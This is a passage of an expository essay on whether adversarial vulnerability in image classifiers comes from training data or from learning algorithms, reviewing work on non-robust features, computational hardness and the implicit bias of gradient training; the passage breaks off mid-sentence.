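# Does Adversarial Non-Robustness Come from the Training Data or from the Learning Algorithm?

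## What adversarial non-robustness is and how a cause could be assigned

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to alter a classifier's answer. The input is most often a photograph, and the classifier is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure fits to labelled examples. In an example from *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025), a network labels a picture of a panda as a wombat after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues documented this behaviour in neural networks in 2013. It also matters outside the laboratory, because small changes to a stop sign can lead a vision system to classify it as a speed-limit sign.

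Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial non-robustness. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) note that most work on adversarial attacks attributes the weakness to the learning algorithm, properties of the data, or both.

### Terms and measurements

Petersen and Zech set three conditions for an adversarial example: the changed input lies within a stated distance of the original, a person would still put both in the same class, and the classifier labels the original correctly and the changed version wrongly. The second condition excludes the uninteresting case in which the change actually produces a member of another class, such as when an image of a panda is turned into an image of a wombat.

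The stated distance is the perturbation radius, written ε, and it must be specified together with a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. Most work uses either the Euclidean norm or the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common setting is a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

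Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the radius. For a classifier *h* and inputs *x* with labels *y* from a distribution *D*,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(h,\varepsilon)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,h(x+z)=y\ \text{ for every } z \text{ with } \|z\|\le\varepsilon\,\right].$$

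At ε = 0 this is just clean accuracy, and it can only fall as ε grows.

Researchers can't try every perturbation of a photograph, so they estimate robust accuracy by attacking the network. A gradient attack computes how the network's loss (its measure of error) changes with each pixel, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the radius if necessary, and usually repeats these steps. An attack can fail even when a perturbation that would cause an error exists, so a weak attack overestimates robust accuracy.

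In a linear classifier, such small steps add up. The score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and its sign decides the class. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1 and the input is a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An attacker who shifts each value by 0.01 in whichever direction pushes the score towards the other class moves the score by about 31. The positive and negative terms of the original score largely cancel, so this shift can easily flip the sign, though no pixel has visibly changed.

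Standard training minimizes the classification loss on unmodified training data with a gradient method. Adversarial training attacks the current network at each step and trains it on the perturbed inputs with their original labels. It is the most widely studied defence and improves robustness considerably, but robust accuracy remains below clean accuracy. In April 2026, the top entry of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the leaderboard with standard models. The 98 leaderboard models for this radius on CIFAR-10 averaged 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, while the best standard model reached 99.50% clean accuracy. The newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024.

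The leaderboard also includes an overstated figure. MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to an already adversarially trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the usual set of four attacks. An attack adapted to the added operation lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the entry that now ranks first.

The Bayes-optimal classifier is the most accurate one possible for a known data distribution. It gives each input its most probable label. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so researchers can compute this classifier only for artificial data. Petersen and Zech show that it is free of adversarial examples only when the data leave no meaningful part of the input space empty. In their counterexample, all the data lie on a horizontal line through the origin, between −1 and 1, and the class is the sign of the horizontal position. A vertical boundary through the origin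 separates the classes, and a point at 0.5 has to move by 0.5 to cross it. A boundary tilted until it is almost parallel to the line also separates them perfectly, but if its weights are 0.1 in the horizontal direction and 0.9 in the vertical, the same point has to move only about 0.055. Both classifiers are Bayes-optimal and have 100% clean accuracy, but a change about nine times smaller is enough to fool the second.

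### What it means to call the data or the algorithm the cause

A trained classifier depends on its training data and its learner. The training data covers which inputs are used, how they are labeled and how many there are. The learner includes the architecture, starting weights, optimizer, loss and length of training. Researchers can test whether either the data or the learner causes non-robustness by changing it, holding the other fixed, and measuring whether robust accuracy changes.

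Gradient descent on a linear classifier moves the weights only along directions that occur in the data. If the data lie on a horizontal line, any vertical weight present at the start therefore stays unchanged. The decision boundary ends up vertical when the weights start at zero, but it ends up tilted, and stays so for a long time, when the vertical weight starts large. The data are the same in both runs, so the learner is a cause of the non-robustness. Now suppose the vertical weight again starts large, but the data are spread over a whole square, with the same rule for the classes. A tilted boundary misclassifies some of the new points, so training corrects it and the classifier becomes more robust. Only the data changed this time, so the data are a cause too.

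This is consistent because the gap in the data permits a fragile solution and the learning algorithm arrives at it, so removing either the gap or the algorithm's tendency to arrive at that solution is enough. It is therefore more useful to ask how much difference each change makes on a given dataset than to ask whether the data or the algorithm is the single cause.

Real experiments need more care than the toy case. They have to measure clean accuracy as well as robustness, since a network that gives every image the same label can't be attacked but is useless. A change of architecture can also weaken the attack without making the network more robust, as MeanSparse partly did. Finding that two optimizers give equally fragile networks doesn't rule out optimization as the cause, because both may share the tendency responsible.

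Leaderboards don't separate the effect of the data from that of the learner. The leading CIFAR-10 model, for example, differs from a standard network in its training method and also used 300 million additional synthetic images. Adversarial training is hard to classify because it changes the inputs the network trains on. It seems most reasonable to count it as a change of learner, because the perturbations come from the network's own current weights and add no new information about the classes.

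The answer may also depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in a hundred classes, the top RobustBench entry has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy at the same radius, a gap of about 33 points, compared with 20 on CIFAR-10. The two leading models differ in architecture and in the number of synthetic images, so this comparison is only suggestive. Theoretical work also suggests that the dataset matters. Xiong and colleagues report that learning a robust classifier takes more examples on some artificial distributions than on others, that a large distance between classes helps, and that some distributions make non-robustness inevitable.

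There are two main explanations for why standard training produces non-robust classifiers. The first is that ordinary data contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but break under small perturbations, and that an accurate classifier will naturally use them. The second is that non-robustness comes mainly from the training method's implicit bias, its tendency to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data.

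### Four possibilities

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, asked why every known learning algorithm, including those designed for robustness, yields vulnerable classifiers. They listed four mutually exclusive explanations. The table adds where the cause would lie under each one and what should help if it is right.

| Explanation | Where the cause lies | What would raise robust accuracy |
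|---|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | The data distribution | Only a different distribution |
| Finding one takes too much training data | The data, in their quantity | More examples, or a learner with better built-in assumptions |
| Finding one takes too much computation | The learner, but every efficient learner equally | Data that give extra hints about the robust solution |
| Nobody has found the right algorithm yet | The learner | A better algorithm on the same data |

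Bubeck and colleagues support the claim that no robust classifier exists by citing a model by Alhussein Fawzi and co-workers, in which a smooth function turns random Gaussian noise into an image. A noise vector in d dimensions has a length of about √d, but when d is large, a step of constant length is enough to carry most such vectors across any boundary between sizeable classes. No classifier can then withstand small changes in the noise, and if the function does not stretch distances much, none can withstand small changes in the image either. But people classify photographs robustly, with few errors. The function that would produce real photographs probably stretches distances so much that the result places only a weak limit on robustness for them.

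The argument that non-robustness comes from a shortage of data rests on work by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, who studied two Gaussian clouds whose centres lie about √d apart. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that withstands a change of constant size in every coordinate takes a number of examples that grows at least like √d. The gap is real but relatively modest, and Bubeck and colleagues proved that it cannot become enormous in a broad class of problems.

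Their theorem runs as follows. Suppose that for every task in some family a classifier with robust error at most δ exists, and that a finite set *F* of candidates contains one for each task. Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, taken here on the worse of the two classes. Then a learner can reach robust error δ + δ′ from a number of examples on the order of

$$\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^{2}}\,\log|F| .$$

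The method checks every candidate and keeps the one with the lowest robust error on the training set. A moderate number of examples is enough to rule out any one bad candidate, and the number needed to rule out all of them grows only with the logarithm of how many there are. With 2^d candidates, as in the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to d. A further argument extends the result to infinite families, including distributions that a neural network can generate, for which the number of examples needed grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers.

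This is good evidence against an exponential need for data, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular benchmark. With δ = δ′ = 0.01 and 2^d candidates, where d = 3,072 is the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the expression comes to about 426,000 examples before any constant factor. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. That may well be enough, since the bound is an upper bound and the choice of candidates is only illustrative, but the theorem doesn't settle the question.

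The method is also too slow to be practical, because it checks every candidate. This leads to the main result of Bubeck and colleagues, that for some tasks no efficient statistical query algorithm exists. Such an algorithm does not use individual examples, only averages of functions over the data, each known up to a small error. This class is very broad and includes stochastic gradient descent, logistic regression and most other known learning algorithms.

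In the hard task, the data look like Gaussian noise in d dimensions, and the two classes differ only within a small hidden subspace. Along each direction in that subspace, the probability of each class is concentrated in narrow spikes, with the spikes of one class falling between those of the other. The spikes are arranged so that both classes match an ordinary Gaussian in mean, variance and many higher moments. Each hidden direction separates the classes only a little, but the separations add up to a distance large enough that anyone who knows the subspace has a very robust classifier. An algorithm that does not know the subspace can learn almost nothing by querying averages over the data, because each query reveals a difference for only a tiny fraction of the possible subspaces.

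So far, both accurate and robust learning are hard for this task. Bubeck and colleagues then added a single coordinate, equal to 0 for one class and to a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can now reach perfect clean accuracy by using that coordinate. But an attacker whose radius exceeds ρ can erase it, so a robust learner must still rely on the hidden subspace. Bubeck and colleagues proved that a robust classifier for this task exists and that a number of examples proportional to d is enough to determine it, but that any statistical query algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d. This holds even if each answer is more precise than any feasible number of real examples could make it.

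A standard linear classifier trained on the construction is accurate and fragile, and the fragile coordinate appears to be the cause. But the same learner, trained without that coordinate, loses its accuracy instead of finding the robust solution. If standard training on real data still yielded an accurate and more robust network after the fragile patterns were removed, that would be evidence that the real data are not like this construction.

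We don't know how far the hardness result applies to photographs. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether hardness can be proved for natural distributions, which is difficult because nobody agrees on what the natural distribution of images is. Their proof also does not cover algorithms that work from individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification, though they believe the task is hard for those too.

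The remaining possibility, that no one has yet found the right algorithm, has become somewhat more plausible since they wrote. In 2018 the best defence they knew of had less than 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius on the order of 0.01 per pixel value. The best figure is now 73.71% at 8/255, or about 0.03. Better algorithms account for part of the gain, but the current leader's training set includes 300 million synthetic images, so a shortage of data may also have been part of the problem.

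## The case for the data: patterns that predict the label but are easily disturbed

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the data view its present form in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, where they called adversarial vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". Earlier work had mostly treated adversarial examples as accidents of high-dimensional space or of overfitting (fitting quirks of the particular training images), which better training might remove. Ilyas and colleagues argued that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use any signal that helps. For such a classifier, a faint pattern that people can't see is as natural a clue as a tail or a pair of ears, as long as both predict "cat" on new images.

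In a later reply to comments on their paper, the same group described the disagreement as a choice between two worlds (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019, *Discussion and Author Responses*). In World 1, the attacker exploits the network's oversensitivity to something unrelated to the classes. In World 2, the attacker exploits the same signals that help the network classify unmodified images. Researchers can tell these apart by training a new network on data in which only the attacker's changes predict the label, then testing it on ordinary images. In World 1, it should do no better than guessing.

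### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a single number, such as a score for how furry an image is. They shift and scale every feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution *D*. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\ge\rho .$$

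The product is positive when the sign of the feature agrees with the label, so ρ says how well the feature predicts the label on average. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still predicts the label after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for each input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right]\ge\gamma .$$

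Here Δ(*x*) is the set of allowed perturbations, and "inf" stands for the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful non-robust feature satisfies the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so the attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong class.

A classifier in this framework is a weighted vote of features:

$$C(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(b+\sum_{f\in F} w_f\, f(x)\Big).$$

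Standard training puts weight on any feature that correlates with the label, and its loss doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. Adversarial training computes the loss on perturbed inputs, so relying on non-robust features increases the loss.

### A fragile classifier that is also the best one

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the consequences exactly for a simple distribution. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, one centred at μ and the other at −μ, and both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary. The most accurate rule is then

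$$\hat y=\operatorname{sign}\left(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\right).$$

When the features vary independently, this gives each one a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose there are two features. Feature 1 has mean *y* and standard deviation 0.5. Feature 2 has mean 0.1*y* and standard deviation 0.02. The weights are

$$w_1=\frac{1}{0.5^2}=4,\qquad w_2=\frac{0.1}{0.02^2}=250 .$$

Feature 2 gets the larger weight because it is more reliable. Its class means are close together, but each is five standard deviations from zero, compared with two for feature 1.

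For an input of class +1, the score averages 4 × 1 + 250 × 0.1 = 29. Its variance is 4² × 0.5² + 250² × 0.02² = 4 + 25 = 29, so its standard deviation is 5.39. The average is therefore 5.39 standard deviations above zero, and the classifier makes about one error in 28 million. If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.12, the best attack lowers both by the full amount, which reduces the score by 0.12 × (4 + 250) = 30.48. Feature 2 accounts for 30 of that reduction. The average score falls to −1.48, or 0.27 standard deviations below zero, and only about 39% of inputs are still classified correctly.

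A classifier that uses feature 1 alone has an average margin of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its clean accuracy is the probability that a Gaussian variable falls no more than 2 standard deviations below its average, which is 97.7%. The same attack lowers the average margin to 0.88, or 1.76 standard deviations, and reduces accuracy to 96.1%.

This matches the formal definitions. After rescaling, feature 2 has a usefulness of 0.98 and feature 1 has 0.89, so standard training should favor feature 2. Under the attack, feature 1's usefulness falls to 0.79, while feature 2's falls to −0.20. At this radius, feature 2 is therefore a useful non-robust feature and feature 1 is a robust one.

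This is a stronger case for the data than the tilted boundary of Petersen and Zech, where a robust classifier was just as accurate. Here the clouds cover the whole plane, so the only Bayes-optimal boundary is fragile, and any learner that reaches the highest possible clean accuracy must learn it. Gaining robustness means giving up some accuracy, about 2.3 points if the classifier ignores feature 2 entirely.

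Ilyas and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker's budget is in ordinary units, so a change of 0.12 counts the same for either feature. The classifier in effect measures in standard deviations, and 0.12 is a quarter of a standard deviation for feature 1 but six standard deviations for feature 2. They proved that, for a fixed total variance, the attacker does the least harm when every direction has the same variance, because the two measures then agree.

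They also derived what adversarial training would learn in this model. It finds the correct means but inflates the variances:

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ shrinks as the attacker's budget grows. In the two-feature example, λ = 100 corresponds to perturbations with a typical Euclidean length of about 0.09. The variance assigned to feature 1 hardly moves, from 0.25 to 0.27, but that of feature 2 rises thirtyfold, from 0.0004 to 0.0122. The weights become 3.7 and 8.2.

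| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with changes of 0.12 per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 4 and 250 | nearly 100% | 39% |
| Feature 1 alone | 4 and 0 | 97.7% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training, λ = 100 | 3.7 and 8.2 | 99.2% | 95.2% |

In this model, adversarial training reduces the learner's reliance on feature 2 without eliminating it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore interpret adversarial training as a prior, a human-imposed preference about which features the learner should rely on. Their theorem uses a simplified attacker that tries to make a point look unlikely for its own class, which isn't quite the same as pushing it towards the other class.

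### Rebuilding images from what a robust network uses

A solvable model doesn't show that photographs contain anything like feature 2. To test whether they do, Ilyas and colleagues altered real training sets and kept the training method the same. They asked whether a standard learner would become robust without the fragile signal or just lose its accuracy, as in the artificial task of Bubeck and colleagues.

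Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. The construction has four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, adversarially on CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean radius of 0.5.
2. For each training image *x*, record the activations *g*(*x*) of the last layer before the output. These numbers are the features that the robust network votes with.
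3. Pick another training image at random, ignoring its class, and change its pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps until its activations are as close as possible to *g*(*x*).
4. Store the result with the label of *x*.

Because the starting image is chosen at random, its contents, including its own fragile patterns, are unrelated to the new label, so a network can't gain by learning them. Only the features that gradient descent added to match the robust network should predict the label. This assumes that the descent leaves other features alone, which Ilyas and colleagues state but can't check directly.

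They then trained a new network on these images by standard training and tested it on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter. They also ran both versions starting from random noise instead of images. The radii are Euclidean. A change of 0.25 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image shifts each value by about 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, and a change of 0.5 shifts each by about 2.

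| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust filter, started from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robust filter, started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, standard filter, started from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
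| Standard, standard filter, started from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy at radius 0.25 from about 4% to about 48% and lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Rebuilding the images is not enough by itself, because the control sets made with a standard network gave almost no robustness. Ilyas and colleagues attacked the network trained on the robust-filter set with up to 2,500 gradient steps and with a different attack loss, and its accuracy stayed near 48%. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so it is unlikely that the images merely encode the old network's weights.

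"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that vulnerability is also a property of the dataset, and not necessarily tied to standard training. CIFAR-10, at least, doesn't behave like the artificial task of Bubeck and colleagues, since the learner kept most of its accuracy when the fragile patterns were removed. But the images were filtered using an adversarially trained model, so a different learner had already found the robust features before standard training began. Besides omitting fragile patterns, the new images may make the robust ones easier to find, which would help if robust learning were computationally hard.

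The new network is also only partly robust. At radius 0.25, its robust accuracy is 34 points below that of the adversarially trained network. Ilyas and colleagues traced part of this gap by testing the new network on three sets of images. Its robust accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt images it trained on, 62.49% on unseen images rebuilt the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. About half of the drop therefore comes from failing to generalize to new images, and the other half from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary ones.

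Little of the robustness remains at larger radii. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the construction and measured 2.0% robust accuracy at radius 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. This radius is a much harder test because it allows changes of up to 1.74 in Euclidean length. Crawford and colleagues believe that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, and later attempts to build better training sets have faced the same gap.

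### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues' robust-filter experiment removes fragile patterns. Their other construction, which distinguishes World 1 from World 2, keeps those patterns and makes everything else useless or misleading.

They start with a standard network trained on the original images. For each image *x* they choose a target class *t* and look for the perturbed image that this network most confidently assigns to *t*:

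$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L_C(x',t),$$

where *L*<sub>C</sub> is the loss of the standard network. On CIFAR-10 the search took 100 gradient steps within a Euclidean radius of 0.5. They then store the perturbed image with the label *t*. A picture of a dog, altered too slightly for anyone to notice, goes into the new training set as a cat. To a person, nearly the whole set looks mislabelled.

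In the version with random targets, *t* is any class with equal probability, so the visible content of an image barely helps predict its label. In the version with shifted labels, *t* is always the next class in the list, so every image of class 3 is labeled 4. The visible content then predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that learns this rule will misclassify ordinary test images.

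Ilyas and colleagues used standard training to fit new networks to each version, then tested them on unmodified images with true labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the network trained on random targets scored 63.3% and the one trained on shifted labels scored 43.7%. Standard training on the original data gives 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, the scores were 87.9% for random targets and 64.4% for shifted labels. These scores are harder to compare with guessing because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in the set.

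These networks learned nothing from the visible content that would help on ordinary images, so Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain features that predict the true classes. In World 1, the networks would have learned to rely on quirks of the attacked network, which would not help them classify real photographs.

One objection is that a small perturbation might also add a little of a robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labelling removes its correlation with the label, but an attack that shifts it by 0.1 towards the assigned class creates a weak new correlation, which a network could learn from. Gabriel Goh, who raised this objection, found that such leakage does give some test accuracy with random targets.

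This can't explain the result with shifted labels, because the robust features there still point strongly to the original class, and a change of 0.1 doesn't reverse them. Ilyas and colleagues checked which rule the network had learned by testing it on images with shifted labels. They also repeated the experiment with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network.

| Network used to make the perturbations | Random targets, tested on true labels | Shifted labels, tested on true labels | Shifted labels, tested on shifted labels |
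|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the source was a standard network, the new network mostly followed the fragile patterns and predicted the true class. A small perturbation can't change a robust network's prediction much, so using a robust source added few fragile patterns. The new network then learned to match the visible content to its shifted labels, and its accuracy on the true labels was 5.8%. The 25.2% in the lower row probably comes from leakage of the kind that Goh described.

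The experiment with shifted labels also closes a loophole in the definitions. Goh (2019) noted in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that adding a useless but easily disturbed quantity to a robust feature produces a sum that counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though all its information about the label is robust. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, but point out that if real non-robust features were like that, an attack would flip only the useless part. A network trained on shifted labels would then learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on the test set.

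Other groups have since reproduced the basic result. Crawford and colleagues got accuracy well above guessing on CIFAR-10 with both versions. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used random targets on five sets of medical images, with a maximum-norm radius of 4/255. Their networks reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Adversarial attacks reduced the networks' accuracy to almost zero.

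Mouton and colleagues also measured how much fragile features help an ordinary classifier. On the tissue slides, a standard network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%, a gap of the kind that the two-feature example predicts. On blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted versions of the same slides, the standard network scored 24.89% and the robust one 45.78%. So the fragile patterns are real, but they are more closely tied to the conditions under which the images were taken. Researchers still disagree about how much of the information in the perturbations concerns the classes and how much concerns only the network that produced them.

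### Why attacks transfer

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different architecture and different training images. This transfer lets an attacker prepare an attack on their own network and use it on someone else's. On the data view, transfer happens because fragile patterns belong to the data distribution. Networks trained separately on samples from that distribution are likely to learn similar patterns, so a perturbation that flips a shared pattern will affect all the networks that learned it.

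Ilyas and colleagues tested this with the shifted-label set made from a ResNet-50. They trained five architectures on it and measured how well each did on the ordinary test set, which indicates how readily that architecture learns the fragile patterns that the ResNet-50 uses. Then they measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. The attacks more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the shifted-label set. The same was true when they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the intended class.

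Nakkiran (2019) tested the opposite case in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and found that a new network can't learn the classes from them. Engstrom and colleagues added his result to their plot and reported that it fitted the trend.

The correlation is good evidence that transfer and learning from perturbations have a common source, though it covers only five architectures. It is weaker evidence that the source is the data. All five are image networks trained by gradient descent, and architectures that resemble a ResNet-50 may learn the same fragile solution because they have similar learning biases. Transfer shows that the networks have something in common, which could be the data, the learner or both.

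Recent measurements make the simplest form of the argument harder to sustain. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that a simple gradient attack transfers weakly between standard networks and more strongly among adversarially trained ones, even across architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise found that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks transfer better, and that perturbations can transfer strongly between standard networks with closely related architectures. If all standard networks used the same fragile patterns, attacks should transfer easily between them. It seems more likely that the data contain many such patterns and that the architecture strongly influences which ones a network uses. That is compatible with what Ilyas and colleagues claim, but it would mean that non-robustness depends partly on the learner.

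### What the two constructions settle

The relabelling experiments show that ordinary image datasets contain signal that a small perturbation can add to an image, and that this signal is enough to classify new images well above chance. They also show that networks learn this signal under standard training even when a robust alternative is available. Fixing faults in the training method, such as overfitting, would therefore not be enough to make networks robust, because using the fragile patterns would still help a network trained only for accuracy.

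These results don't establish that networks are fragile only because they learn patterns that predict the label but are easily disturbed. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim this. They note that vulnerability may also arise in other ways, and Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which contain no such patterns, show that it does. Engstrom and colleagues say they did not mean to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset. A dataset may contain useful non-robust features that only some architectures can learn.

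The robust-filter set refutes the claim that some part of standard training, such as gradient descent or the ResNet architecture, makes networks fragile whatever the data. But most defenders of the algorithm view need only claim that standard training favours a fragile solution when the data allow more than one. In the shifted-label experiment, for example, both the visible content and the perturbations predicted the training labels, so a network could have fitted them using either. Standard training favoured the perturbations, by 43.7% to 16.2%.

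Ilyas and colleagues also describe a two-feature dataset in which a boundary can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss still gives an accurate but fragile boundary, because the fragile feature also predicts the label. Adversarial training on the same data gives the robust one. Changing the training method therefore removes the fragility without the loss of accuracy that robustness required in the Gaussian example.

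## The case for the algorithm: gradient training settles on a fragile network when a robust one exists

To blame the algorithm, one has to show that gradient training settles on a fragile neural network even when an accurate and robust one exists, and that it does so because of how the training works. Several groups have proved this for two-layer ReLU networks on artificial data.

A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of the input, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A two-layer network adds up the outputs of many such neurons:

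$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

The sign of *N*(*x*) is the predicted class. Neurons with positive *v*<sub>j</sub> push the output toward class +1, and the others push it toward class −1. When *b*<sub>j</sub> is negative, the neuron outputs zero unless the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds the threshold −*b*<sub>j</sub>.

### What training does once the network fits the data

In classification, the implicit bias of gradient training comes largely from the loss. The exponential loss, e<sup>−q</sup>, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e<sup>−q</sup>), both depend on *q* = *y N*(*x*), the network's output multiplied by the true label, so *q* is positive when the answer is correct. Neither loss is zero for any finite *q*, so once every training example is classified correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger.

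As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest *q* dominate the gradient. Suppose two examples have *q* = 5 and *q* = 10. Under the exponential loss, the first has about 150 times as much influence as the second. Doubling every weight in a two-layer network multiplies its outputs by four, so the values become 20 and 40, and the first example then has almost 500 million times as much influence. Further training changes the weights almost entirely to suit the first example, so it tends to raise the network's normalized margin, which is the smallest *q* relative to the overall size of the weights.

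Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li in 2019, and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky in 2020, made this precise for homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by α multiplies its output by a fixed power of α, which is α² for the two-layer network above. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, restate the result as follows. Train a homogeneous ReLU network by gradient flow with the exponential or logistic loss, and suppose that at some time the summed loss falls below 1, which means that every training example is classified correctly. Then the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to a KKT point of the problem

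$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i,$$

where θ stands for all the weights together. Finding the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side is the same as maximizing the normalized margin. A KKT point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a solution to a constrained problem. It need not be the best solution, or even the best among nearby ones.

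For a two-layer network, the conditions give an explicit formula for each neuron:

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,s_{ij}\,x_i .$$

λ<sub>i</sub> is never negative, and it is zero unless *q* is exactly 1 for example *i*. *s*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if example *i* activates neuron *j*, 0 if it does not, and between 0 and 1 if the example lies exactly on the neuron's activation boundary. Each neuron's weights are therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. In a neuron that pushes the output toward class +1, the positive examples that activate it have a plus sign and the negative ones have a minus sign. The proofs of non-robustness start from this formula.

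### Why a large margin in the weights need not mean a large distance in the input

For a linear classifier without a constant term, maximizing the margin maximizes robustness, because the output divided by the length of the weight vector is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. In a two-layer network, the margin measures the output relative to the size of all the weights, while the distance to the boundary depends on how fast the output falls as the input moves. That rate depends on which neurons are active at the input or would become active nearby.

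Vardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with *d* training examples, one along each coordinate axis, all of length √d and half of them in each class. Take *d* = 10,000, so that each example has length 100. Consider two networks, each with one neuron pointing at each example:

- With thresholds, *w*<sub>j</sub> = 2*x*<sub>j</sub>/*d* and *b*<sub>j</sub> = −1. Each example activates only its own neuron and is 50 away from activating any other, so no shorter change can flip the answer.
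- Without thresholds, *w*<sub>j</sub> = *x*<sub>j</sub>/*d* and *b*<sub>j</sub> = 0. Each example is exactly on the edge of activating every other neuron. An attacker can add 4/*d* times the sum of the 5,000 examples of the opposite class, a change of length 2√2, or about 2.8. It raises the output of each of the 5,000 opposing neurons by only 0.0004, but together these add up to 2, and the network's output on a positive example goes from 1 to −1.

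Both networks output +1 or −1 on every training example, but the network without thresholds needs much smaller weights. If each neuron is rescaled so that its weights in the two layers have equal norm, which doesn't change the function, the squared weights add up to about 0.02 per neuron without thresholds and about 2 with them. Margin maximization therefore strongly favours the fragile network.

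### Nearly orthogonal training points

The example compares two networks that Vardi and colleagues built by hand. Their theorem covers every network that gradient flow can converge to. The training set has *m* points of length √d. No two have an inner product larger than *p* in absolute value, and at least a fraction *c* of them belong to each class. The number of points must satisfy

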